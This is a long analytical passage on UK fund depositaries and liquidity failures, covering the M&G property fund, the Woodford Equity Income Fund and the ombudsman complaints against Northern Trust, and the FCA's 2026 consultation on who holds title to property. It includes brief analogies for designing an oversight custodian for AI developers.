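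The suspensions also affected people who had never bought a property fund directly, because many life insurance and pension policies invest through such funds. At one point in August, up to 72 insurance-linked funds, with £3.8 billion of assets, were delaying some payments. Payments on death or when a policy matured continued as normal.

Nine of the 15 daily-dealing funds never closed, and withdrawals from them slowed quickly from about mid-July. The FCA's *Review of property funds and liquidity risks*, which drew on contact with more than 60 firms, concluded that suspensions and similar tools had helped stop market uncertainty from getting worse. That conclusion is hard to test because nobody knows what would have happened if the other six funds had stayed open. The FCA also acknowledged that news of the first suspension might have led people to withdraw money from other funds, but it could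 not separate that effect from the shock of the referendum.

### M&G Property Portfolio from 2019 to 2026

By the end of October 2019, M&G's fund had shrunk to £2.54 billion and owned 91 commercial properties. M&G suspended it again on 4 December. M&G (2019) blamed sustained withdrawals when political uncertainty over Brexit and changes in the retail industry made buildings hard to sell. At the end of December, the fund had only 4.8% of its assets in cash, according to MoneyAge's *M&G Property Fund remains suspended*.

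The pandemic then lengthened the closure. Valuers attached a "material uncertainty" clause to their figures because they were much less confident than usual about what the buildings were worth. M&G said that reopening would depend on raising enough cash and on the valuers lifting the clause.

The fund reopened on 10 May 2021. M&G (2021) reported that it had sold, or exchanged contracts on, 38 properties at a combined price 0.1% below their valuations, and that cash had risen to 33.2% of the fund. This is good evidence that M&G avoided a fire sale, but it does not show that investors avoided a loss, because the fund's valuations could themselves have fallen since December 2019.

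Investors continued to receive income while the fund was closed, and M&G waived 30% of its annual charge. M&G also changed the fund to make another closure less likely. The fund would normally keep about 20% of its assets in cash, a large share for a fund meant to invest in property. It would also quote separate buying and selling prices, with the full dealing costs built into the gap, so that departing investors bore more of the cost of leaving.

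Investors kept withdrawing money despite these changes, and by 17 October 2023 the fund had shrunk to £567 million, according to Investment International (2023). Two days later, M&G suspended the fund for a third time and announced that it intended to close it permanently. M&G explained that such an announcement usually prompts a rush of withdrawals. If the fund had stayed open, a limited number of investors would have got their money immediately and the rest would have had to wait for the buildings to sell.

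| Payment during the wind-up | Amount | Approximate share of investors' holdings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | £91 million | 17% |
| May 2024 | £50 million | 12.5% |
| September 2024 | £46 million | 13.5% |
| December 2024 | £60 million | 21% |
| April 2025 | £44 million | 21% |

M&G had expected to sell everything in about 18 months. Portfolio Adviser's *M&G closes property funds after 2.5 years* attributed the delay to a weak market for commercial property in 2024. M&G sent out the last of the money in June 2026 and told investors not to expect any more (M&G, 2026). Someone who wanted to sell on the day the fund closed waited more than two and a half years to receive all their money. Even without panic or time pressure, selling a portfolio of buildings took far longer than a daily-dealing fund allows.

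### What the depositaries did

The depositaries intervened, at least in the suspensions. Managers need the depositary's agreement to suspend a fund, so the depositaries must have agreed to the 2016 suspensions. M&G's announcements record that the depositary agreed to the December 2019 suspension, to its continuation in January and December 2020, and to the fund's closure in 2023. The depositary also took part in the decision to reopen the fund in 2021.

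In every publicly documented case, the manager proposed the suspension and the depositary agreed. There is no sign that any depositary used its own power to require a suspension or refused a manager's request. This may be because the managers were right each time. The FCA expected depositaries not to agree automatically. In early July 2016, it brought a group of managers and depositaries together to discuss closing every property fund at once. It worried that closing them all together would further damage confidence, and left each firm to decide for itself.

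The depositaries look more passive in the years before the referendum. Neither the FCA's 2017 paper nor its later review mentions any depositary that had challenged daily dealing in property funds. Depositaries may have warned managers privately without either document recording it, but any such warning led to no change that the FCA thought worth reporting.

The depositaries had plenty of opportunities to ask how easily the buildings could be sold. A manager needs the depositary's consent to buy a building, so the depositaries would have approved the purchases that made these funds so illiquid. The rules for those purchases required good legal title, a price of no more than 105% of an independent valuation, and no more than 15% of the fund's assets in one building. A fund could follow all of these rules and still own nothing that it could sell within a month.

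Daily dealing was legal too, so a depositary checking for breaches would not have found one there. A depositary had to oversee dealing and pricing but not, in any detail, whether the fund could raise cash fast enough. The rules inherited from Europe did require managers to keep a fund's investment strategy, liquidity and redemption terms consistent. A determined depositary could have asked how a fund with 90% of its money in buildings met that standard, but it would have been questioning a design that was common in the industry and that the regulator accepted. Most of the daily-dealing funds also got through 2016 without closing.

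In its review, the FCA found that depositaries had been an effective, independent check on managers in normal conditions, but did not appear to have fully considered what they should do under stress. It also criticised managers, who generally had no adequate plans for valuing their buildings in a crisis.

A custodian of AI models could easily end up in the same position. If the law let a developer offer a new model to millions of customers on the day it finished training, a custodian that checked only for breaches would have no grounds to object. It could help to stop access in an orderly way once something had gone wrong. To act earlier, it would need a duty to assess the risk itself, roughly like the one the FCA later gave depositaries.

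### The rules from September 2020

The FCA opened the discussion in February 2017 by asking about minimum cash holdings, longer notice periods, separate treatment for professional investors, and whether it should sometimes order suspensions itself. It suspected that managers were reluctant to be the first to suspend, for fear of damaging their reputations. But an order to suspend a whole class of funds might frighten investors even more. The FCA did not intend to ban open-ended funds from owning buildings, or to stop ordinary investors from buying such funds, partly because a ban could set off the withdrawals it was trying to prevent.

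The FCA consulted on detailed proposals in October 2018 and published the final rules in *Illiquid assets and open-ended funds and feedback to Consultation Paper CP18/27* (2019). The rules took effect on 30 September 2020, by which time M&G's fund had been suspended for almost ten months.

Most of the new duties apply to what the FCA calls a fund investing in inherently illiquid assets, or FIIA. This is a retail fund outside the UCITS regime that either aims to keep at least half its money in such assets or has done so for at least three continuous months in the past year. Inherently illiquid assets include buildings, infrastructure projects and most unlisted securities. A fund is not a FIIA if its redemption terms reflect the time it would typically need to sell its assets, so a manager can avoid these duties by giving up daily dealing.

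Rule 6.6.4BR sets out what the depositary of one of these funds must do:

- It must regularly make its own assessment of how quickly the fund could sell its assets and what risks this creates.
- It must take reasonable care to oversee the manager's systems for managing those risks, using its own assessment to do so.
- It must have an escalation procedure for possible breaches, like the one a UCITS depositary needs.

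The first duty is the most important change, because a depositary that estimates for itself how long a building would take to sell can notice when the manager is too optimistic. If it relies on the manager's estimate, it can check only whether the manager has followed its own procedures. Suppose a manager assumes that it can sell a shopping centre in three months, but the depositary finds that similar centres have been taking nine. The depositary then has a specific reason to question the manager's plan for a run of withdrawals, although it still cannot force the manager to hold more cash or to stop offering daily dealing.

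The manager must write a contingency plan for a liquidity crisis, including how the manager will work with the depositary. It must also get written confirmation from the other firms it relies on that they can do their part. This responds to a failure in 2016, when some platforms were not ready to process the suspensions promptly.

Another rule makes suspension the default if the manager and depositary do not agree to keep a fund open. The FCA had proposed that a retail fund must suspend dealing whenever its valuer expressed material uncertainty about buildings that made up at least 20% of its assets. Managers objected that they would lose all discretion. Valuers did not want their opinions to trigger suspensions automatically, and the FCA accepted that some might hesitate to express uncertainty as a result. Under the final rule, the fund must still suspend dealing unless the manager has good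 reason to think that staying open is better for investors and the depositary agrees. They have until the end of the second business day to decide, and the manager must review a decision to stay open at least every two weeks.

A manager ordinarily needs the depositary's agreement to suspend a fund, but here it needs that agreement to keep the fund open, so the fund closes if the depositary is undecided or slow. This may be the most useful part of the reforms for anyone designing an AI custodian. A comparable rule could require a developer to suspend access to a model when outside testers said they could no longer trust their safety results, unless the custodian agreed that access should continue. The custodian would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, but it would have to make a difficult judgement within days, under great pressure to agree from a developer losing money every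 hour.

The new rules did not remove the mismatch, and the FCA said it would not measure their success by how often funds suspended. M&G's fund still offered daily dealing when it reopened in 2021, and it had to close two years later. In 2020, the FCA also consulted on requiring property fund investors to give notice before withdrawing, as JD Supra reported. A notice period would have addressed the mismatch more directly by giving managers time to sell property.

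The depositary's new duty leaves a large gap because it does not cover UCITS. The rationale is that these funds should already hold mostly assets they can sell easily. A UCITS may not put more than 10% of its money into unlisted securities, but a listed share can still have hardly any buyers. The LF Woodford Equity Income Fund, which suspended in June 2019, was a UCITS, so the duty would not have applied to its depositary even if the rules had already been in force. The FCA delayed publishing the rules while it considered what that case meant, then published them without including UCITS and said it would look at whether to extend them.

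## The Woodford Equity Income Fund, 2014 to 2019

The LF Woodford Equity Income Fund stopped letting investors withdraw money on 3 June 2019 and never reopened. It owned company shares, which are usually much easier to sell than buildings, and as a UCITS it had to follow stricter investment rules than the property funds. Its depositary, Northern Trust, spotted and reported all three of the fund's breaches of the limit on unlisted shares. The fund failed anyway, mainly because of risks the limit did not cover.

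### Who ran the fund

Neil Woodford was a star fund manager whose firm, Woodford Investment Management, launched the fund in May 2014. The firm had two roles, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to the fund's authorised corporate director (ACD). As sponsor, it designed the fund and hired the ACD, Link Fund Solutions (known until 2017 as Capita Financial Managers). Link then delegated the choice of investments back to Woodford's firm, so Link was supervising the business that had hired it. Northern Trust held the assets and oversaw Link.

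The fund grew to about £10 billion by May 2017 and had generally beaten the British stock market until then. In April 2017, Woodford's firm began moving money out of large global companies and into British ones, many of them smaller. The fund then lagged the market and investors withdrew money, and by the end of May 2019 it was worth about £3.6 billion.

### Unlisted shares that became listed

The Woodford fund bought its first unlisted shares a month after it opened and made 68 unlisted investments over its life. By August 2017 it was so close to the 10% limit on such holdings for a UCITS that Woodford's firm stopped making new unlisted investments. The fund still went over the limit on 21 November 2017, 2 February 2018 and 6 March 2018.

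Woodford's firm had promised more money to four of these unlisted companies: Sabina Estates, Ombu, Industrial Heat and BenevolentAI. It told them it could not provide the money unless their shares were listed on a stock exchange, which would take the shares out of the 10% count. Link did not know about these conversations. Between December 2017 and March 2019, all four listed shares on a small exchange based in Guernsey. Three of them listed only the shares the fund owned.

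Between the listings and the suspension, the four companies' shares traded on the exchange only once, when the fund bought Sabina shares from another Woodford fund. So Link still had to estimate what the shares were worth, as it had when they were unlisted.

| Share of the fund's value | May 2017 | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares whose value Link had to estimate | 0.2% | 12.4% |
| All shares whose value Link had to estimate | 8.8% | 21.5% |

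The unlisted part of the fund barely changed over these two years, so anyone watching only the 10% limit would have seen little reason for concern. But from December 2017, the holdings whose value Link had to estimate always made up more than 10% of the fund.

Link understood some of this at the time. When Woodford's firm proposed the Sabina listing, someone at Link called it "at best a sideshow" that would do nothing for liquidity. Link correctly kept the newly listed shares in its slowest-selling category. But the FCA criticised Link for not adequately considering that each listing also made room for more investments of the same kind.

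An AI custodian could have the same trouble with any rule that depends on a label. If a cap on training computation covered only registered data centres, a developer could stay under it by moving work to an unregistered one.

### Selling the easiest assets first

Hard-to-sell shares can become a larger proportion of a fund even if the manager buys no more of them. For example, a £1 billion fund might hold £100 million, or 10%, in hard-to-sell shares and the rest in large listed companies. If investors withdraw £200 million and the manager raises the money by selling only shares in the large companies, the hard-to-sell shares are still worth £100 million but make up 12.5% of the remaining £800 million. If withdrawals reach £500 million, the proportion rises to 20%.

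If hard-to-sell assets make up a fraction *s* of a fund and investors withdraw a fraction *w* of its value, those assets then make up *s* / (1 − *w*) of what remains, provided that the manager sells none of them and prices stay the same. This share rises increasingly fast as investors withdraw more. Starting from 10%, it reaches 12.5% after they have withdrawn a fifth of the fund's original value, 20% after half and 40% after three quarters.

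To avoid this, the manager can sell the same proportion of every holding, which is called vertical slicing. To raise £500 million, it would sell £450 million of the large companies and £50 million of the hard-to-sell shares, which would stay at 10% of the fund. This is hard to do because selling half of a stake in an unlisted company can take months and may require a large discount. A fund that cannot sell in time can ask investors for notice or suspend dealing.

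The Woodford fund's own figures show the effect. Holdings that Link had to value by estimate were worth roughly £890 million in May 2017 and £770 million in May 2019. They had shrunk in pounds, yet their share of the fund had more than doubled because the rest of the fund had shrunk much faster. (The totals also reflect purchases, sales and changes in valuation.)

New purchases made the problem worse. According to the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2025) to Woodford's firm, the fund sold about £2.2 billion of shares and bought about £0.9 billion between 31 July 2018 and the suspension. Overall, these trades reduced its holdings of easily sold shares and increased its holdings of hard-to-sell ones.

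### How Link measured liquidity

Link could see that the fund's holdings were becoming harder to sell. In November 2017, one of its analyses described the fund as having reached a "tipping point", and the next month someone at Link wrote of the "perilous state of the liquidity". But the way Link measured liquidity made the fund look more liquid than it was.

Link's main model sorted the fund's holdings into four groups by how long they would take to sell, from within a week to more than 180 days. Link assumed that the fund could sell as many shares a day as the whole market normally traded, without moving the price. The usual assumption is 20% to 30% of normal trading. If the fund owned 10 million shares in a company and a million of the company's shares were traded on a typical day, the holding would take 10 days to sell under Link's assumption, but 40 days at 25%.

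Link argued that a second, cautious assumption made up for this. Its model counted none of a holding as sold until the fund could have sold all of it. The two assumptions might roughly cancel out for some holdings, but not for the slowest to sell. If a holding took 150 days to sell on Link's assumptions, the model counted all of it as saleable within 180 days. At 25% of normal trading, the sale would take 600 days, and the fund would still have 70% of the holding after 180 days.

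In May 2018, Link decided that no more than 35% of the fund should be in the slowest group, and no more than 70% in the two slowest groups combined. One person at Link told the FCA that these limits simply reflected the state of the fund and were meant to stop it getting worse. Woodford's firm thought it had agreed only to discuss any breaches. Both firms came to treat the limits as an acceptable way to run the fund.

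By the end of September 2018, the slowest group made up 37.41% of the fund, above the 35% limit. Woodford's firm had been pressing Link to change how it measured trading volumes, and Link agreed to use a 12-month average that covered all exchanges. Under the new method, the same fund had 24.6% in the slowest group. Link did not change the limit. On 18 October, a Link committee heard that the fund had more liquidity than earlier figures had indicated.

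The next day, Link received a report from an outside expert, who called Link's trading assumption optimistic and recommended reviewing it. Link did not change the assumption. The FCA recalculated the figures, assuming 25% of normal trading and giving credit for partial sales, and found that the slowest group had been above 35% continuously from October 2018.

Link's stress tests were also too mild. One assumed that trading in large companies' shares would fall by 20% and in smaller companies' shares by 40%. The FCA calculated that the chance of falls this big was between one in seven and one in five for large companies, and between one in five and one in four for the smallest. Link never tested what would happen if the fund's largest investor, Kent County Council, left during heavy withdrawals by ordinary investors. From September 2018, the fund could not have paid everyone in that situation.

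Link did push Woodford's firm to act, but without much force. In December 2018 it asked the firm to cut hard-to-value assets from 19% of the fund to less than 10%, but set no deadline. The firm promised a fuller reply but never sent one. A week after the request, someone at Link privately described the firm's short-term actions as "risible".

### Suspension and liquidation

On Friday 31 May 2019, Kent County Council told Woodford's firm that it wanted all its money back, about £237 million or 6.5% of the fund. Link had expected the council to withdraw in stages if it ever left. On Monday 3 June, Link suspended the fund, and Northern Trust agreed to the decision.

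The fund had promised to pay departing investors within four business days, but by this point it could have sold only 8% of its assets within seven days. Even so, the FCA found that paying the council would have taken the fund only 1% over one of its liquidity limits. The fund was about to fail yet was almost within the limits meant to protect it, which suggests that those limits were far too loose.

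Link announced on 15 October 2019 that it would wind up the fund instead of reopening it. The winding-up began on 18 January 2020, according to the FCA's page *LF Woodford Equity Income Fund investigation*. Many of the remaining assets sold for much less than their recorded values.

### The cases against Link and Woodford

In April 2024, the FCA found that from 31 July 2018 to the suspension, Link had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence and to treat its customers fairly. The FCA ordered Link to pay £298,403,919 in restitution, or any lower sum payable under a scheme of arrangement, a court-approved settlement with investors.

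The restitution figure covers only part of what investors lost. To calculate it, the FCA added up the money the fund raised by selling assets between November 2018 and the suspension. Nearly all of that money had gone to investors who were leaving. The FCA then worked out how much more the remaining investors would have received if everyone had shared the money equally. The figure largely excludes losses from Woodford's poor choice of shares.

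Link did not have £298 million, so under the scheme it agreed to give up substantially all of its value. Its Australian parent company added about £60 million, for a total of up to £230 million. Of the investors who voted, 93.7% supported the scheme. Link did not admit liability. The FCA did not fine Link because the money would have come out of investors' compensation. It would otherwise have proposed a penalty of £50 million, or £35 million if Link had settled early.

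This was the third time the FCA or its predecessor had publicly censured the firm but chosen not to fine it because it was paying compensation. The first censure, in 2012, concerned the Arch cru funds, whose liquidity the firm had also failed to monitor properly. Those funds had invested through a Guernsey company listed on a Channel Islands exchange.

The FCA has also decided to fine Woodford's firm £40 million. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2025) to Woodford would fine him £5,888,800 and ban him from managing funds sold to ordinary investors and from holding senior management roles. When it announced the decisions in August 2025, the FCA said that Woodford did not accept that he had any responsibility for overseeing the fund's liquidity. Woodford and his firm have taken their cases to the Upper Tribunal, which can overturn the FCA's decisions, so the findings against them are provisional.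 The cases were still pending in late August 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Sharing views or providing regulated investment advice?* (2026).

In June 2026, the FCA asked a court to stop Woodford and his new business, W4.0, from giving investment advice without authorisation. W4.0, an online subscription service based in the United Arab Emirates, rejects the FCA's description of the service and says it had been making changes to satisfy the regulator (Grice, 2026, *We do not accept the FCA's characterisation*). This case has no bearing on who was responsible for the fund's collapse.

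The FCA criticised only Link in its notice to the firm, and it did not examine what Northern Trust had done. Two investors had complained to Northern Trust before the notice came out. Both cases went to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms free of charge.

### The complaints against Northern Trust

Mr M invested about £148,000 through his pension in January 2017, a few months before the fund's peak, and put his losses at more than £64,000. Mr C invested just under £35,000 in late 2014. The same ombudsman at the Financial Ombudsman Service rejected both complaints in 2025, Mr M's in *DRN-5111923* and Mr C's in *DRN-5111975*.

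Both men argued that Northern Trust had let Link and Woodford's firm fill the fund with shares it could not sell. Mr M added that the unlisted shares were overvalued, so investors who left took out too much at the expense of those who stayed. He also listed warning signs that he thought should have prompted closer oversight, including billions of pounds in withdrawals, the Guernsey listings, and an earlier fine for breaches involving Woodford.

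Northern Trust replied that its job was to oversee Link, not to choose or value investments. It had reported all three breaches of the 10% limit to Link and the FCA. It had also checked that Link had a suitable policy for valuing unlisted shares, a committee to apply it and access to outside valuers. In its view, holding it responsible would mean either expanding its legal duties or judging it with hindsight.

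The ombudsman's investigator found that Northern Trust had gone to meetings about the fund's liquidity and reviewed Link's processes, but had not raised vertical slicing. In April 2018 it satisfied itself that Link's stress testing was adequate, and it did not ask Link to revisit the tests in the 14 months before the fund closed. The investigator accepted that Northern Trust could have done more to check that the tests still suited the fund. However, the guidelines did not say how often it should check, and he thought Link would probably have given the same assurances again.

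The ombudsman agreed with the investigator. He found that Northern Trust had monitored liquidity separately from Link, and had also looked at shares that companies had promised to list within a year, which did not count towards the 10% limit. He accepted that the depositary's role had to be "more than merely perfunctory", but found that it did not have to "re-perform" Link's work, which included judging whether the companies that planned to list were sound.

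There is a good case for this conclusion. If a depositary had to repeat everything the ACD did, investors would pay for the same work twice, and each firm might check less carefully because it expected the other to catch any mistakes. Better checks by Northern Trust also might not have saved the fund, because Link had known about the problem since November 2017 and had failed to make Woodford's firm fix it.

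The decisions are less convincing on Mr C's main argument. He agreed that Northern Trust did not have to do Link's job, but said it had to make sure Link did it. The ombudsman answered that most of Mr C's points were about Woodford's choice of shares, and that a depositary has no duty to second-guess those choices. Some of the points were about share choices, but the complaint that nobody had made sure the stress tests were fit for purpose was not.

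The ombudsman also relied on evidence that Northern Trust had met industry standards. Mr M had quoted an FCA statement that some depositaries took a "narrow view of their own role", and that they should check whether a valuation process was effective as well as whether it existed. If the industry's standards were too low, meeting them is weak evidence that a depositary took enough care.

The FCA found that investors who stayed in the fund were left with hard-to-sell assets because of the way Link let the fund pay those who left. Woodford's bad share choices explain why the investments lost value, but not why the remaining investors were left with those assets. The investigator's view that the fund would have failed anyway because of his choices is therefore hard to reconcile with the FCA's findings.

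### Checking a process and checking a result

A depositary can check that a fund has a process for managing a risk, or it can check whether the process works. For the Woodford fund, the first would mean checking whether Link had a liquidity policy, ran its stress tests on schedule and reported the results to the right committee. The second would mean checking whether the fund could pay a tenth of its investors if they left the following week.

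Process checks take little work and do not require the depositary to understand investments as well as the manager does. They also catch some serious failures, such as an ACD that has no stress tests. But Link would have passed most of them, because it ran tests daily, set limits, held meetings and required contingency plans. The tests were bad, and a depositary could have found that out only by examining their inputs or results.

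Northern Trust could have done this without redoing Link's work. It could have picked 10 of the fund's largest holdings, looked up how many shares in each normally traded, and worked out how long the fund would need to sell them. That might have taken an analyst a day or two, and it would have exposed Link's assumption that the fund could sell as many shares as the rest of the market combined. The outside expert who reviewed Link's methods in October 2018 objected to that assumption.

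The dates strengthen the complainants' case. After April 2018, when Northern Trust last satisfied itself about the stress tests, Link introduced new liquidity limits, replaced its main method of measurement and changed the tests. Three more of the fund's companies also listed in Guernsey. Link's assurances in April 2018 were therefore about different tests on a noticeably different fund. The investigator may be right that Link would have repeated them, but that matters only if Northern Trust would have accepted them without looking at the figures.

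Northern Trust was found to have monitored liquidity separately, but neither decision gives the results. If they showed the fund deteriorating, it is unclear why Northern Trust did not press Link harder. If they showed nothing wrong, the monitoring was probably poor, since the FCA later found that by most measures the fund was among the least liquid of more than 200 similar funds.

The two decisions also describe Northern Trust's work differently. The ombudsman wrote in Mr M's case that Northern Trust was monitoring Link's stress testing, but in Mr C's case that Northern Trust was itself stress testing the mechanisms Link had in place. The first description better fits the investigator's view that Northern Trust did not have to replicate Link's tests. If the second were accurate, Northern Trust would have had its own evidence about whether the fund could pay.

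An AI custodian would face the same choice. It could check only that a developer had a safety policy, had tested a model for dangerous abilities and had shown the results to its board, or it could also rerun a sample of the tests or try some that the developer had not chosen. The second approach costs more and needs people who understand the models. It would be especially valuable if the developer changed a test soon after a model had failed it, as Link changed its measurements when the fund was over the limit. It would help to require developers to show the custodian results from both the old and new methods whenever they change how they measure a risk.

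### Powers that went unused

Link had several ways to protect the investors who stayed, and Northern Trust had some of its own.

| Power | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Require the manager to sell a slice of every kind of asset | Link | Link never required it |
| Ban further purchases of hard-to-value shares | Link | Link did not impose a ban |
| Make investors give notice before withdrawing | Link, under the fund's prospectus | Link did not use it |
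| Suspend dealing | Link, with Northern Trust's agreement; Northern Trust could also require it | Link did not seriously consider it until Kent County Council asked for its money |
| Demand information about the stress tests | Northern Trust | It did not ask Link to revisit them after April 2018 |
| Require Link to reverse forbidden purchases | Northern Trust | The Guernsey shares fell outside the 10% limit, so this power was little help |
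| Report problems to the FCA | Northern Trust | It reported the breaches and shared the outcomes of its meetings |

Suspension was the strongest of these powers, but using it early would have been difficult. The FCA believes that an earlier suspension would probably have been better for investors. In the autumn of 2018, however, the fund was still paying everyone who asked to leave, so Northern Trust would have struggled to show that the circumstances were exceptional. It would have had to stop many thousands of people from withdrawing their savings because of a forecast, against the wishes of both Link and Woodford's firm, and it would have faced angry complaints if the forecast was wrong.

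Demanding information would have carried much less risk. Northern Trust could have asked Link to show how the fund would pay if its largest investor and many smaller ones withdrew at the same time. A poor answer would have given Northern Trust a specific concern to raise with Link's board and then with the FCA. It could also have asked whether a fund with so many slow-selling assets should still promise payment within four business days.

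Going to the regulator might not have been enough. The FCA was already asking Link about the fund's liquidity in May 2018. At the suggestion of Woodford's firm, Link removed the mention of a proposed limit on slow-selling assets from a slide it had prepared for the FCA. It later described the figures to the FCA as "guidelines". A depositary with its own measurements could have given the FCA an account that Woodford's firm had not edited.

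### Fees and other business

The ombudsman's decisions do not include Northern Trust's fee. At an illustrative rate of 0.01% of the fund's value a year, a depositary would have earned about £1 million a year at the fund's peak and £360,000 a year by the time of the suspension. The £298 million restitution figure equals more than 800 years of the lower fee, or about 165 years if the rate were five times as high.

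A fee of £360,000 might pay for two or three experienced analysts, leaving nothing for the depositary's other work. A percentage fee also falls as investors leave, and in this example it would have dropped by almost two thirds while the fund was becoming riskier and needed more oversight. An AI custodian's fee would work better if it rose with the danger of the models the custodian oversaw, or at least did not fall when the developer ran short of money.

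Link was responsible for far more money than it earned. It ran about 175 funds and had revenue of about £42 million in the year before the suspension, or roughly £240,000 per fund. The restitution figure for the Woodford fund alone was seven times Link's total annual revenue, and investors received as much as they did only because Link's parent company chose to contribute.

Northern Trust also appears to have done administrative work for Link. The ombudsman's investigator noted that the two firms had separate agreements for depositary and administration services, and found no evidence that this arrangement had contributed to the fund's mismanagement. Mr M asked whether Northern Trust's staff also worked for Link or used its systems, and whether the firm had any financial interest in the fund beyond its fees. The Financial Ombudsman Service recorded his questions, but in its decision it did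 not answer them in detail or mention any other work by Northern Trust for Woodford's businesses.

A second contract need not compromise a depositary and can give it a better view of the fund's records, but it also gives the depositary more to lose if it falls out with the ACD. Link's 175 funds made it an important potential client for any depositary, even one that had no other contract with Link.

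## The 2026 dispute over depositaries holding title to buildings

Depositaries of property funds legally own buildings that they did not choose and do not manage. Recent safety laws could make them and their directors criminally liable for how someone else runs those buildings, and their representatives have warned that some depositaries may stop serving such funds. On 21 May 2026, the FCA opened a consultation, CP26/16, on letting depositaries give up legal title to the buildings while remaining responsible for them.

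The dispute directly affects 30 funds, which held £13.1 billion of property at the end of 2025. Eight of the 12 depositaries that serve authorised AIFs work for these funds. More funds may be affected, because the same problem arises when a fund joins a partnership, as many do to invest in private markets. The depositary then has to be the partner, and if the partnership asks for money that the fund doesn't have, the depositary might have to pay. UCITS are not affected because they cannot own buildings directly.

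### Liability without control

The problem comes from two sets of rules that nobody designed to work together. The rules inherited from Europe require the depositary of an AIF only to verify that the fund owns its buildings and to keep records of them. Britain's own rules for authorised funds also require the depositary, or a nominee it controls, to be the registered owner. The European rules limit which tasks a depositary may delegate, and registering buildings is not one of them. A depositary whose fund has a large manager therefore cannot pass the title to anyone else. The FCA calls this a regulatory failure and blames its own outdated rules.

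Owning a building always carried some risk. The legal owner can have safety and environmental duties, and may need licences to sell alcohol or put on public entertainment. Depositaries told the FCA that the risk had grown sharply in recent years, and pointed to three laws:

- The Building Safety Act 2022, which is in force, sets a high minimum standard for managing certain buildings safely.
- The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law, deals with protecting premises from attack. It will take effect in the next few years and cover more buildings than the 2022 Act.
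- The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005, which Parliament and ministers have since amended, covers fire safety.

Some of these laws expose, or will expose, the registered owner of certain buildings to prosecution. If the owner is a company, the 2022 Act extends that liability "one level down only", to the company's directors, managers and similar officers. Some of the laws could also impose large financial liabilities on the owner.

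Suppose a fund manager hires a firm to maintain the safety systems in one of the fund's buildings, and the firm skips its inspections. The building's registered owner is a nominee company whose directors work for the depositary. These directors did not hire the firm and may never have visited the building, but they could face prosecution because their company is the registered owner.

A depositary that no longer accepted this risk could refuse to let a fund buy such buildings, and might indirectly force the manager to sell those it already had. The FCA thinks many depositaries would do so if the rules stayed the same. It also doubts that any reasonable fee would persuade a depositary to expose its staff to criminal liability for risks they cannot control. It expects the extra fee for the financial and reputational risks would be more than funds could afford, even without the threat of prosecution.

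Most of the evidence for this threat comes from depositaries and managers, who both want the rules changed, and the FCA concedes that the harm has not yet fully occurred. The industry says that some funds have already had to give up investments, but the FCA could not estimate how many. The threat is still believable, because a director has little reason to risk a criminal record for a service that earns the firm a modest fee.

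### Passing title to the manager's group

The FCA proposes to let the depositary delegate registration to an affiliate of the manager, meaning another company in the same group. The affiliate would then be the legal owner. Neither the manager nor the fund could take the role.

Independent companies could not hold title to the buildings either, but the FCA doubts that any would want to. It knows of no commercial firm that has taken on the role for funds with small managers, where the rules already allow it. The FCA also ruled out outside firms that choose a fund's investments, because a manager that wanted to dismiss such a firm would first have to re-register the buildings in someone else's name.

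Delegation would be optional, which matters because changing the registered owner is expensive. The FCA puts the cost at 0.5% to 1.5% of the value of a British commercial building. If the 30 funds' £13.1 billion were all in such buildings, re-registering them all would cost about £65 million to £200 million, and investors might have to pay.

For buildings in the UK, the affiliate would have to be a company registered under the Companies Act 2006, which requires at least one human director. Otherwise, a group could use an entity whose only directors were other companies, and there might be no person to hold responsible under the safety laws.

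The depositary would have to make sure that several protections were in place:

- The affiliate holds the building on trust for the depositary and does not pass the registration to anyone else.
- The affiliate keeps detailed, up-to-date records of what it holds.
- Nobody can transfer the title without the depositary's written consent.
- Nobody can change who directly controls the affiliate without the depositary's written consent. The FCA suggests giving the depositary a special share with the necessary voting rights.
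- Outside lawyers have advised that the arrangements achieve all of this, at an estimated cost of £5,000 for each delegation.

The depositary would remain as liable for the registration as if it had kept the title.

At present, no company in a large manager's group may own the fund's buildings. The proposal would let an affiliate of the manager own them. As Simmons & Simmons' *FCA CP26/16* notes, the rules would not stop the manager from controlling the affiliate. The FCA expects that the affiliate's directors would often be existing employees of the manager's group, and the affiliate would not need FCA authorisation. The depositary would no longer own the buildings but could veto any transfer of them.

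The FCA accepts that this creates new risks. A dishonest manager could more easily transfer a building's title improperly if it controlled the company holding that title. The affiliate could also become insolvent. If it owed builders £2 million, for example, its liquidator might try to sell the fund's £40 million office block to pay them. That claim should fail because the affiliate only held the building on trust, but the fund might be unable to sell the building until the dispute was settled. Groups may well set up a separate company for each building, which would at least keep one building's debts from affecting the others.

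According to the FCA, investors would lose money only if the depositary escaped liability or could not afford to pay. The FCA considers existing rules on depositaries' finances sufficient. However, the 30 funds own an average of nearly £440 million of property each, so a smaller depositary could struggle to cover the loss of even one fund's buildings.

The veto over changes of control also has a gap, because it covers only direct control of the affiliate. If another company bought the manager's whole group, the affiliate would still have the same immediate parent, so the depositary apparently could not veto the purchase, even though the buyer would ultimately control the building's legal owner.

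### Consumers' and property firms' responses

The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2026), an independent body that advises the FCA on consumers' interests, called the depositaries' present position untenable. It agreed that moving title to an affiliate was probably the best solution, provided the depositary kept a high degree of oversight. It expects the depositary to monitor the registered owner's solvency and whether the manager or its affiliate is endangering the building's value. It also wants the manager, the affiliate and the depositary each to document the risks and their own roles.

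The Panel also asked the FCA to consider whether the affiliate's directors might have conflicting duties. Directors must normally promote their company's interests, so if the affiliate were short of money, they might want to borrow against the building or delay repairs, which could harm the fund's investors. A trust restricts what the directors can do with the building but does not remove their incentive to put the affiliate first.

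Real Estate:UK, a trade body with more than 500 member organisations, supported letting depositaries delegate but wanted a different long-term solution. Bungay, in *Real Estate:UK response to FCA 26/16 Registration of authorised fund assets*, called the FCA's plan a "sticking plaster" and asked for changes to Acts of Parliament, the OEIC Regulations and COLL. An OEIC would then own its buildings itself. A restriction at the Land Registry, which records land ownership in England and Wales, would block any sale or other dealing without the depositary's written consent.

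Ireland already does something similar. The fund or its manager holds title there, and an entry on the register either requires the depositary's consent to a sale or ensures that the depositary learns of the sale. Bungay's response also covers Austria, Denmark, Germany and Norway, using information from local law firms, and describes no arrangement in which the depositary holds title to a building. In Norway, the fund owns a company that owns the building, and the depositary looks after the shares in that company.

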